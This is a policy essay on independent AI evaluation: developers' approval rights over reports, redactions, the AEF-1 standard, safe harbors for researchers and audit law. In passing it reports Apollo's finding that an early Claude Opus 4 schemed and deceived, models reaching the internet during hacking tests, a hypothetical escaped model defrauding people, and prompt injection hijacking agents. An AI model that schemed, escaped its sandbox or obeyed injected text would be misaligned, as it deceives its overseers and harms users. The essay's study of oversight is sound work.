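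OpenAI's publication clause lets evaluators use their results for non-commercial research and education, but they need prior written permission to reveal confidential information, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication. OpenAI treats everything an evaluator learns from a non-public model as confidential, and it counts a model as non-public if the public cannot use it on the proposed publication date. Results from the released version of a model may therefore fall outside this part of the definition of confidential information, while it still covers results from earlier versions or from copies without safeguards, which are often the versions evaluators most need to test.

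METR's report on GPT-5 did require OpenAI's approval. Its note on independence stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, and METR repeated this in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, later listed what METR had redacted from the GPT-5 report:

- details and specific wording of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI
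- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1, six days before publication

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The claim is believable, and a list of what is missing is more than most evaluators offer. But everyone who can confirm the claim works for METR or OpenAI. METR warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

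METR and OpenAI also describe the purpose of the review differently. METR understood it as a confidentiality check, while OpenAI says it also checks for factual accuracy. Checking accuracy is useful because an evaluator that misread a log should find out before it publishes. But a right to withhold approval gives a developer much more power than a chance to point out mistakes. Because AI evaluation methods are so unsettled, a developer can sincerely regard most unwelcome conclusions as inaccurate.

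SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, says developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information, but have no authority to redact results to hide unfavorable findings. It says it follows these principles in every assessment, and it has tested OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms than the ones OpenAI published, or it may have a similar contract and trust OpenAI not to use its full rights.

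Anthropic tried another arrangement in 2025, when it asked METR to review its report on whether its models might sabotage the company. METR (2025) read the unredacted version and reported that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately and had justified them on balance. Asking an outsider to judge the redactions is an easy and sensible protection, but it works less well when most of the evidence is missing, as METR found in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

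Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026. He proposed giving embedded evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish, Krywko reported. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose from the start. That seems too strong, since a report that explained how to steal a model would make everyone less safe. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, objects more persuasively that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial rather than technical. For Amodei's rule to work, someone other than Anthropic needs to decide whether each redaction is allowed.

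### Timing, scope, indemnity and termination

A developer can influence an assessor's report by choosing when and how deeply the assessor tests the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the forum's members, which are large AI developers, bring in assessors at the times and depths they think most likely to produce meaningful results. They have practical reasons for this, since a half-trained model may not be worth testing, but it also lets them schedule an evaluation so close to release that an adverse verdict would come too late to matter. METR noted in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software.

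Evaluators also have to narrow their scope when they don't have enough access. METR had assessed whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it left this risk out of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, explaining that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. It also relied on OpenAI's word for several important assumptions, including that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR told readers that it had not verified these statements. If one of them were wrong, METR could wrongly pass a model even if nobody had asked it to change its report.

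*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much power over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. An evaluator that has to leave its notes on the developer's computers may be unable to defend its findings if the developer disputes them.

OpenAI's published excerpts contain no indemnity clause. A small evaluator should be very careful about promising to cover a developer's losses, because one mistake can affect several developers. The misconfiguration at Irregular affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and OpenAI says its models also reached the internet from Irregular's hacking tests. It would be much more useful for the developer to indemnify the evaluator against lawsuits by outsiders, and OpenAI, unlike the Warhol owners, could afford to honor that promise.

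The excerpts don't mention termination either, but a developer seldom needs to terminate a contract. Most evaluations concern one model or last a few weeks, so the developer can just not arrange the next one, without breaching a contract or owing anyone an explanation. The evaluator may not know whether it lost the work because of its last report, its price, or a better rival.

### What AEF-1 makes evaluators disclose

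On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a voluntary standard with a checklist. The standard covers the evaluator's access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency of methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

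SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it complies. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, has searched the standard for loopholes. The table lists SecureBio's disclosures beside the gaps he identified in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

| Subject | What SecureBio discloses | Gap, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which versions it tested, and whether its access was too limited | Hope of future access can shape the current report |
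| Money | Whether the developer funded the work | Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies |
| People | Other conflicts relevant to the assessment | The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Redactions | Whether they materially affect its conclusions | None noted |

Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. To make his case, he imagines that a man named Andy leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father, who also invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy worries that if his report is critical, he will lose both the job and the next evaluation.

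Most of these gaps look easy to fix. The forum could quickly add pending job offers and donors' holdings to its checklist. Future access is a much harder problem, because nearly every evaluator would disclose that it hopes to test the next model, and this wouldn't help readers tell which evaluators had softened their reports.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected to who runs and funds the forum's members. He pointed out that the same people sit on several boards, that some members' staff have worked for AI companies, and that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have spent heavily on reducing existential risk from AI. These ties are real and worth disclosing, but they don't all bias evaluators in the same direction. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient, while one whose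 donors think AI may kill everyone has a reason to be alarming. Having either incentive is worse than having no stake, and the two are unlikely to cancel out in any particular report.

Outsiders also find it hard to check whether an evaluator meets the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects using public documents. The contract terms were not public, so its assessments of access and independence had to rely on whatever indicators were visible.

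### Evidence that access affects what evaluators report

Bauer-Kahan said in October 2026 that evaluators feel they "have to be careful" because they want companies to let them back in. She then asked what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts, according to a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. Her remarks suggest that the hope of future access affects what evaluators report.

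Her account is second-hand, and she did not name the evaluators or the companies, or give an example of something an evaluator had left out. She was also promoting laws meant to deal with conflicts of interest, so she had a reason to repeat the remark. "Careful" might mean softening conclusions, but it might only mean protecting trade secrets and double-checking the numbers. The remark is still useful because evaluators who feel this pressure can hardly complain about it publicly under their own names.

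METR's admission that its relationships with developers influenced its *Frontier Risk Report* is better evidence because it came from the evaluator itself. The influence METR described affected minor parts of the report, and METR did not report changing a conclusion. One would expect an honest evaluator to yield to pressure on minor points first.

An evaluator can publish an adverse verdict and still work with the developer afterwards. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report using non-public material and concluded in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic and METR still worked together on an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR published in September.

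In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and said it had largely fixed the problem in the final model. Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic a few months later.

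These cases show that an evaluator can criticize at least one developer and be invited back, but not that this is typical. The public learns of an adverse verdict only if the evaluator delivers it and the developer allows its release, so the most intimidated evaluators and the least tolerant developers are missing from the sample. Both verdicts also did fairly little harm to Anthropic. METR found that an argument was inadequate, rather than that a model was dangerous, and Apollo objected to a version that customers never used. A finding that would have stopped a major release would be a much harder test.

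### Three disputes over control of the results

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch disclosed the funding only on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

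Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back as a check. There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, though Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power, a stronger internal setup and a different set of problems in its own tests. Epoch published this result about its own funder's model, which suggests candor. The secrecy still caused harm, because readers in November could not take the funding into account.

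HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms, to audit one of its assessments. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected in *Fast Company* that it covered only a narrow use of the software. The audit did not examine the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn the most criticism. Readers also had to accept confidentiality terms before they could download it.

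HireVue said it had stopped using face analysis because its research found that this added little to what the software could learn from applicants' words. That may well have been true, but the audit was still narrow. O'Neil's firm could have done everything properly and still had its reputation attached to a claim it had not tested. Contracts should therefore limit how the client describes the work and let the auditor correct the client in public.

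The Evolv case comes closest to what critics fear, a developer editing bad results out of an evaluator's report. Evolv sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons at schools and stadiums. A center at the University of Southern Mississippi tested them and issued a favorable public report. IPVM, a publication that covers security equipment, then found that Evolv had helped edit the report and that a private version contained worse results. The BBC reported in 2022 that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs.

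Evolv replied that publishing details of what a scanner misses would help attackers. AI evaluators make the same argument, often rightly, when they withhold instructions for dangerous biology. But a school can't decide whether to buy a scanner without knowing roughly how often it misses knives, and the public version could have given that figure without describing how to carry one through. SecureBio's practice of stating whether redactions materially affect the conclusions would have shown readers that the omission mattered. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners, and Evolv settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

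In each of these disputes, the company's influence came from the contract, the money, or control over what readers saw, and nobody sued an evaluator.

### Whether losing access matters more than a lawsuit

Fear of losing access probably influences evaluators that work inside AI companies or test models before release more than fear of a lawsuit does today. The accounts from METR and Bauer-Kahan are about access and relationships rather than legal bills, and withholding access costs developers far less than suing.

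A rough calculation shows how losing access could be a bigger risk to an evaluator than being sued. Suppose, for illustration, that an unfavorable finding brings a 1% chance of a suit that costs $7 million to defend and a 10% chance of losing access. The expected legal bill is $70,000, so the risk of losing access matters more if access is worth over $700,000 to the evaluator. An organization built around testing unreleased models would surely value access at more than that. If the chance of a suit were also 10%, access would have to be worth over $7 million.

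Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers for income. METR receives no evaluation fees, so a developer can hurt it only by withholding access or tokens. Apollo and Irregular can also lose revenue. The UK AI Security Institute's budget doesn't depend on its findings, though ministers might question funding an institute that can't get the newest models.

The ranking probably reverses for people who test public models through an ordinary account. They have no access to lose beyond that account, and often no lawyer or insurance. The ranking could also change for everyone once mandatory audits begin. A developer that must hire an auditor every year can't punish auditors by going without one, although it can still pick a friendlier one.

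Better data would settle much of this, and the most useful would be a public register of every evaluation of a frontier model, recording who did it, what the evaluator could see, who paid, and when the work began and ended. Researchers could then check whether evaluators that published critical findings got access to the developer's next model less often than those that published favorable ones. If developers dropped 30% of critical evaluators and 10% of the rest, researchers would need about 62 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR has published 12 partnership reports in three and a half years.

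Examining the evaluators' own files would show sooner whether they soften findings mainly for fear of lawsuits or for fear of losing access to models. A trusted outsider could compare drafts with published reports under a confidentiality agreement, and classify each change as a corrected error, a protected secret or a softened finding. The outsider could also ask staff privately what they had feared when they made the change. If most of them had feared losing access to the next model, protection from lawsuits would leave the larger pressure in place. If most had feared legal action, that protection would help a great deal, even though hardly anyone has been sued.

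## Safe harbors and other legal protection for evaluators

In AI, "safe harbor" can refer to two kinds of legal protection. An evaluator safe harbor protects people who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits or loss of access. A developer safe harbor reduces a developer's liability because it passed an outside assessment. A developer safe harbor does not protect the evaluator, and it can make it riskier for the evaluator to report a negative result, because the developer then loses legal protection as well as sales.

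### Shields for developers that pass

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a safe harbor for developers. Under the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would choose private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system later injured someone, its developer and any business that used the system could raise the certification as a complete defense in court, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

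The committee imagined a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, objected that courts already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A developer with a meaningful certificate could show it to the court as evidence of reasonable care. If the certifier's standards were poor, immunity would take away the victim's claim for no good reason. The lawyers have a financial interest in such claims, but their objection seems right, because immunity changes the result only when the developer would otherwise have lost, and a careful developer would usually have won anyway.

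Senator McNerney agreed to weaken the liability shield for developers in California's SB 813. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could rebut that presumption with evidence. By July 2026 the bill focused on standards for auditors, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed no immunity for developers among the bill's terms.

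Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, proposed giving developers limited immunity in exchange for voluntary certification. A government commission would license several private organizations to set standards and certify developers. Certified developers would be immune from civil suits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and they would remain liable if one of their own models escaped and started defrauding people. If the government revoked a certifier's license for negligence, all the developers that organization had certified would also lose their immunity, so developers would have some reason to avoid a lax certifier.

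Ball compared AI developers to power companies, which nobody sues when a customer misuses electricity. Brundage and colleagues agree that the case for shielding developers from liability is strongest for deliberate misuse that they could not have prevented even by following best practices. They warn that giving developers broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

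A developer safe harbor also increases the pressure on evaluators. If a certificate saved a developer $50 million a year in expected damages (an illustrative figure), a refusal to certify would cost the developer that much, plus any lost sales. The developer would have more reason to fight the refusal or look for a more lenient evaluator. The Senate committee feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

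### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known plan for an evaluator safe harbor. It proposes that developers make two public promises to people who test released models.

Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

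Under the technical promise, which concerns access, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeal for any suspension and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Because a developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. This would also stop developers from admitting only the researchers they like.

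In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the developer's policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid harming users or disrupting the service
- stop, report and delete the data if they come across other people's information

Researchers might have to prove afterwards that they had met these conditions, but the developer could not be the only judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

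Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The companies' legal protections for researchers were mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The reviewers found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three companies. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research.

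Their evidence on how this affected research is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers apparently chose milder tests to avoid trouble, such as studying text instead of more provocative images. The sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it may understate the problem. But the people in it wanted a safe harbor, which could have led them to overstate it.

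In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor for AI evaluators, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later endorsed the idea. Under such a plan, a company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges, for instance when a researcher gets an image generator to produce something illegal. A promise not to suspend an account also doesn't oblige a developer to share its next unreleased model, so the proposal would help an independent researcher far more than an evaluator like METR, which needs access before release.

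### What developers have promised since

In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre also led, added proposals for a standard flaw-reporting form, disclosure programs that accept safety problems as well as security ones, and a shared center to pass each report to every affected company. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A researcher who checks this may need several developers to grant legal protection, because one company can't waive another's claims.

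Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper. Anthropic began paying for certain "jailbreaks", or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Klyman and colleagues wanted governments to require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

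In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to exempt that research from conflicting terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told the news site CyberScoop that a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

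On paper, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance fixes the "sole discretion" problem. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. But each company has to opt in to the AI version, while HackerOne turns on its ordinary security version by default for new programs. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also covers only research reported to the company while its program is active, on systems that the company owns or controls. If an agent under test gets into someone else's computers, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the owner can still sue.

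In its bug bounty terms of May 2026, Anthropic still limited its promise not to sue to researchers who had acted in good faith "in our sole determination", language similar to what Longpre and colleagues had criticized two years earlier. The program excluded jailbreaks, though Anthropic invited people to report them by email. Anthropic also asked researchers not to reveal a flaw until it had confirmed in writing that they could. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent. This bounty also excluded jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for dangerous ones, including those involving biology.

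Safety evaluators spend much of their time testing whether safeguards hold, and the public programs protect that work least clearly. These programs are still useful, and a company has good reasons not to pay for every rude answer someone gets from a chatbot.

### Action by governments

In 2024, the US Copyright Office refused a proposed exemption from Section 1201 that would have let researchers get around technical protections to test AI systems for bias and harmful outputs. NTIA, which the office must consult, supported the idea. The office considers exemptions every three years.

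Petitioners must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that an exemption is justified (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The office found too little evidence that Section 1201 had significantly deterred this research (HackerOne, *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*). Deterrence is hard to prove because researchers who avoid a project seldom leave a record of doing so.

Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said that denying the exemption for AI security research was not a judgment on the policy (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Advocates were fairly pleased because the office had clarified that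 common ways of testing AI don't violate Section 1201 (Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*). But an exemption would not have protected researchers from account suspensions or from the other laws a company can use against them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They can skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's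 chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

The code also contains a safe harbor for evaluators who test models after release. Signatory developers must not retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators they admit for running tests or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is far better for evaluators than OpenAI's published contract terms, which require the company's approval of the text and set no such deadline.

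The code's main weakness is that a developer can decline to sign it, as Meta did. Developers also write the criteria for choosing which evaluators get this access. A developer can still retaliate by turning an evaluator down for the next model and saying that someone else was better qualified, which is the hardest form of retaliation to prove.

### Keeping someone responsible for harm

Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader safe harbor for evaluators in January 2026, covering auditors with inside access as well as outside researchers. They worried that liability would deter auditors from assessing the riskiest systems.

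The proposed safe harbor would protect auditors from both lawsuits and loss of access, but only if they had followed established best practices, such as working under disclosed rules, reporting problems responsibly and not taking or misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions, which a professional oversight body could help define. Developers could also offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

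They also wanted to avoid a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. Suppose a certified medical chatbot gives dangerous advice and a patient suffers $2 million in injuries. If the developer is immune because it passed an audit, and the auditor is immune because it acted in good faith, the patient has to pay for the injuries.

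The simplest way to avoid this gap would be to keep developers liable whether or not they passed an audit. They control the system, earn most of the money from it and are usually better able to pay. Evaluators could then have strong protection against suits by developers without leaving victims uncompensated.

Lawmakers might also cap what an evaluator owes to victims, which would make evaluators easier to insure. But a cap would reduce the penalty for a false pass. In the earlier decision model, an evaluator with a $0.5 million fee expected a false pass to cost it $100,000. A cap at ten times the fee would cut this to $10,000, making it even more tempting to approve an unsafe system.

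### Which tools reduce the cost of a lawsuit

In that model, the evaluator won every suit over a correct adverse verdict but still expected to spend $350,000 per verdict on legal defense. Immunity from damages would not have saved it any money. A protection is worth much more if it ends a weak case before the parties exchange documents and question witnesses.

#### Anti-SLAPP laws

Anti-SLAPP laws are the best existing protection for evaluators who are sued over what they publish. Under California's version, the defendant must first show that the suit arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least minimal merit, and the exchange of evidence normally stops while the judge decides. A defendant that wins at this stage recovers its legal fees, as Consumers Union did from Sharper Image.

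Evaluators can't always rely on anti-SLAPP laws. State anti-SLAPP laws don't cover federal claims over trade secrets or hacking, and a contract claim over a broken non-disclosure agreement may easily have the minimal merit it needs to proceed. These laws also may not protect confidential reports. DoubleVerify sold advertisers private reports on websites, and the video company FilmOn sued over labels that linked its sites to adult content and copyright infringement. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that the state's anti-SLAPP law did not protect these reports because they did not contribute to public debate. An evaluator that publishes its findings therefore has a better chance of getting a lawsuit dismissed early than one that sells them privately.

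Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but their strength varies and there is no federal one. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 that lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early in cross-border cases, and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into their own laws. The directive could help an evaluator who is sued in another country over a report.

#### Covenants and indemnities

An evaluator can ask the developer for a covenant not to sue before starting work. The board that authenticated Andy Warhol's art had one, but could not use it to get allegations of intentional wrongdoing dismissed. A covenant also binds only the people who sign it, so a developer's shareholders, for example, could still sue.

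A clause requiring the developer to pay both sides' legal fees if it loses would make the covenant stronger. The clause would have to bind only the developer, because otherwise a small evaluator might settle for fear of paying the developer's lawyers as well as its own.

An indemnity makes someone else pay for a lawsuit, though it doesn't shorten the case. It makes sense for a developer to promise to cover suits by outsiders over an evaluator's unfavorable findings or over accidents the developer caused. Evaluators should be more reluctant to accept this protection for false passes, and the public should be reluctant to let them. If the developer pays whenever the evaluator wrongly approves a system, the evaluator has less reason to look for problems.

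#### Insurance

Insurance spreads the cost of lawsuits without reducing it. Suppose 20 evaluators form a pool, and each has a 5% chance every year of a suit that costs $7 million to defend. The pool would face an average of one suit a year, so each member would have to contribute $350,000 a year. If an early-dismissal law cut the defense cost to $300,000, each would pay $15,000, which even a small nonprofit could afford.

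Evaluators also cannot fully rely on insurance. The Warhol foundation waited about six years for its insurers to repay most of its costs, and The Midas Project could not buy coverage after OpenAI subpoenaed it. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have started excluding AI-related harm, while others offer special AI coverage.

#### Immunity for medical peer review

Hospitals ask panels of doctors to judge whether a colleague is competent, and a doctor who loses the right to work there may sue the panel. After a surgeon in Oregon won a large verdict against doctors involved in reviewing him, Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. It protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they:

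- reasonably believed they were improving the quality of care
- made a reasonable effort to find the facts
- gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing
- reasonably believed that the facts justified their decision

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions until the doctor shows otherwise.

In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008), a heart specialist sued a Dallas hospital and several doctors after the hospital restricted his work. A jury awarded him about $366 million in 2004, but four years later a federal appeals court ruled that the defendants were immune and owed nothing. The defendants still spent eight years in court. A judge can make a doctor who loses such a suit pay the reviewers' legal costs, but only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or in bad faith.

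Most US states also bar the use of peer-review records as evidence in malpractice suits. AI evaluators' records usually have no such protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and warns that similar orders could make developers less willing to give evaluators access. It suggests that evaluators agree to notify the developer of any legal demand for their records and ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. That seems better than making the records secret, since they may contain a victim's best evidence of what the developer knew.

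#### New York's bill for art experts

After the Warhol and Haring boards closed, the New York City Bar Association drafted a bill to protect art authenticators. It covered recognized experts giving good-faith opinions, as long as they had no financial interest in the artwork beyond their fee. The bill would have required plaintiffs to set out specific facts supporting every part of their claim at the start, and would have allowed experts who won to recover legal fees.

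The first version, introduced in 2014, also required the plaintiff to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil suits. Legislators later dropped this requirement. The state Senate passed the bill in 2015, but the Assembly did not, and later attempts also failed.

The bill might not have saved the Warhol board. Simon-Whelan alleged a conspiracy in detail, so he might have met the requirement for specific facts, and he had no money to pay the board's fees. A similar law would work better for AI evaluators, because developers could afford to pay.

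| Tool | What it blocks | Effect on defense costs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-SLAPP law | Weak claims over public speech | Cuts them if the case ends early | Federal claims, confidential reports, plausible contract claims |
| Covenant not to sue | Suits by whoever signed it | Cuts them only if the signer keeps the promise or a court enforces it quickly | Allegations of intentional wrongdoing |
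| Indemnity | No suits | Moves them to the signer | Signers who can't pay |
| Insurance | No suits | Spreads them among policyholders | Exclusions, slow payment, higher premiums |
| Peer-review immunity | Most claims for damages | Cuts them only if a judge applies it early | Disputes over whether reviewers acted reasonably |
| New York art bill | Claims without specific facts | Would have cut or repaid them | Never enacted |
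| Technical safe harbor | Suspension of accounts | None | No right to test the next model |

### Whether immunity would protect bad evaluators

The main objection to protecting evaluators is that some will be careless and others too close to the developers they examine. California business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, want auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, according to a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

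These groups represent companies that might want to sue an auditor, but their argument deserves a serious answer. Wrongly failing a model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars and keep a useful product off the market. If the evaluator had mixed up two models or run the wrong version of a test, the developer would justifiably feel wronged.

Requiring good faith would exclude evaluators that lie, take bribes or use their findings for extortion, but not those that are honest but careless. Disputes over good faith can also be expensive. Suzuki's case against Consumers Union nearly reached trial because Suzuki could point to evidence of what the staff had been thinking. A developer with enough money could similarly search an evaluator's emails for signs of bad faith, such as a joke about wanting the model to fail.

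In the decision model, early dismissal of every suit reduced the expected legal cost of an adverse verdict from $350,000 to $15,000. Suppose instead that one suit in five is fully litigated over the evaluator's good faith and costs $7 million, while the rest are dismissed early at a cost of $300,000 each. The average suit then costs $1.64 million, and the expected cost of an adverse verdict rises to $82,000. This is less than a quarter of the $350,000 expected without protection, so the protection still has value with a good-faith condition.

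Lawmakers could avoid many of these disputes by tying immunity to conditions that a judge can check from documents. An evaluator could qualify by writing down its test plan in advance, keeping its logs, giving the developer a chance to correct factual errors, and publishing the developer's reply. An evaluator that skipped these steps would lose its immunity and face an ordinary negligence claim. This would partly answer the business groups, because evaluators would still be liable for obvious carelessness. But an evaluator could meet every condition and still run a bad test. A professional body that can suspend incompetent auditors would probably deal with that better than a lawsuit.

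Granting immunity only for adverse verdicts would address the problem of captured evaluators, which favor the developer and harm the public by approving unsafe systems. Users and investors could still sue over a false pass under the existing rules. The peer-review act similarly shields reviewers from lawsuits by doctors they discipline but preserves patients' rights to sue over negligent care.

But one report can contain both critical and favorable findings. An evaluator might find that a model's defenses against hacking are weak and that its biological safeguards are adequate. The immunity would have to apply to each finding separately, or an evaluator could add a minor criticism to protect a careless approval. A hedged finding would be harder to classify, but courts could ask whether a reasonable reader would take it as a warning or as reassurance.

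Immunity for adverse verdicts would also make evaluators more likely to reject safe systems to protect themselves. The documented conditions would help, and so would excluding evaluators with a stake in a rival developer, much as the New York bill excluded experts with an interest in the artwork. Lawmakers could also let a developer ask a court or an independent panel to correct a wrong finding, but not claim damages. The developer could then restore its reputation without exposing the evaluator to bankruptcy over an honest mistake.

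## Rules on who selects, pays and oversees AI auditors

Even if a developer can't sue its auditor, it can hire a more lenient one the following year. Lawmakers could prevent this by taking the choice of auditor away from developers, as the Gujarat trial did with factories. But the main American laws of 2026 let developers choose and pay their own auditors, and give almost no protection to an auditor that reaches adverse conclusions.

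### The laws and bills of 2026

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits, starting in 2028, of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using over 10^26 computing operations. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not have to be audited.

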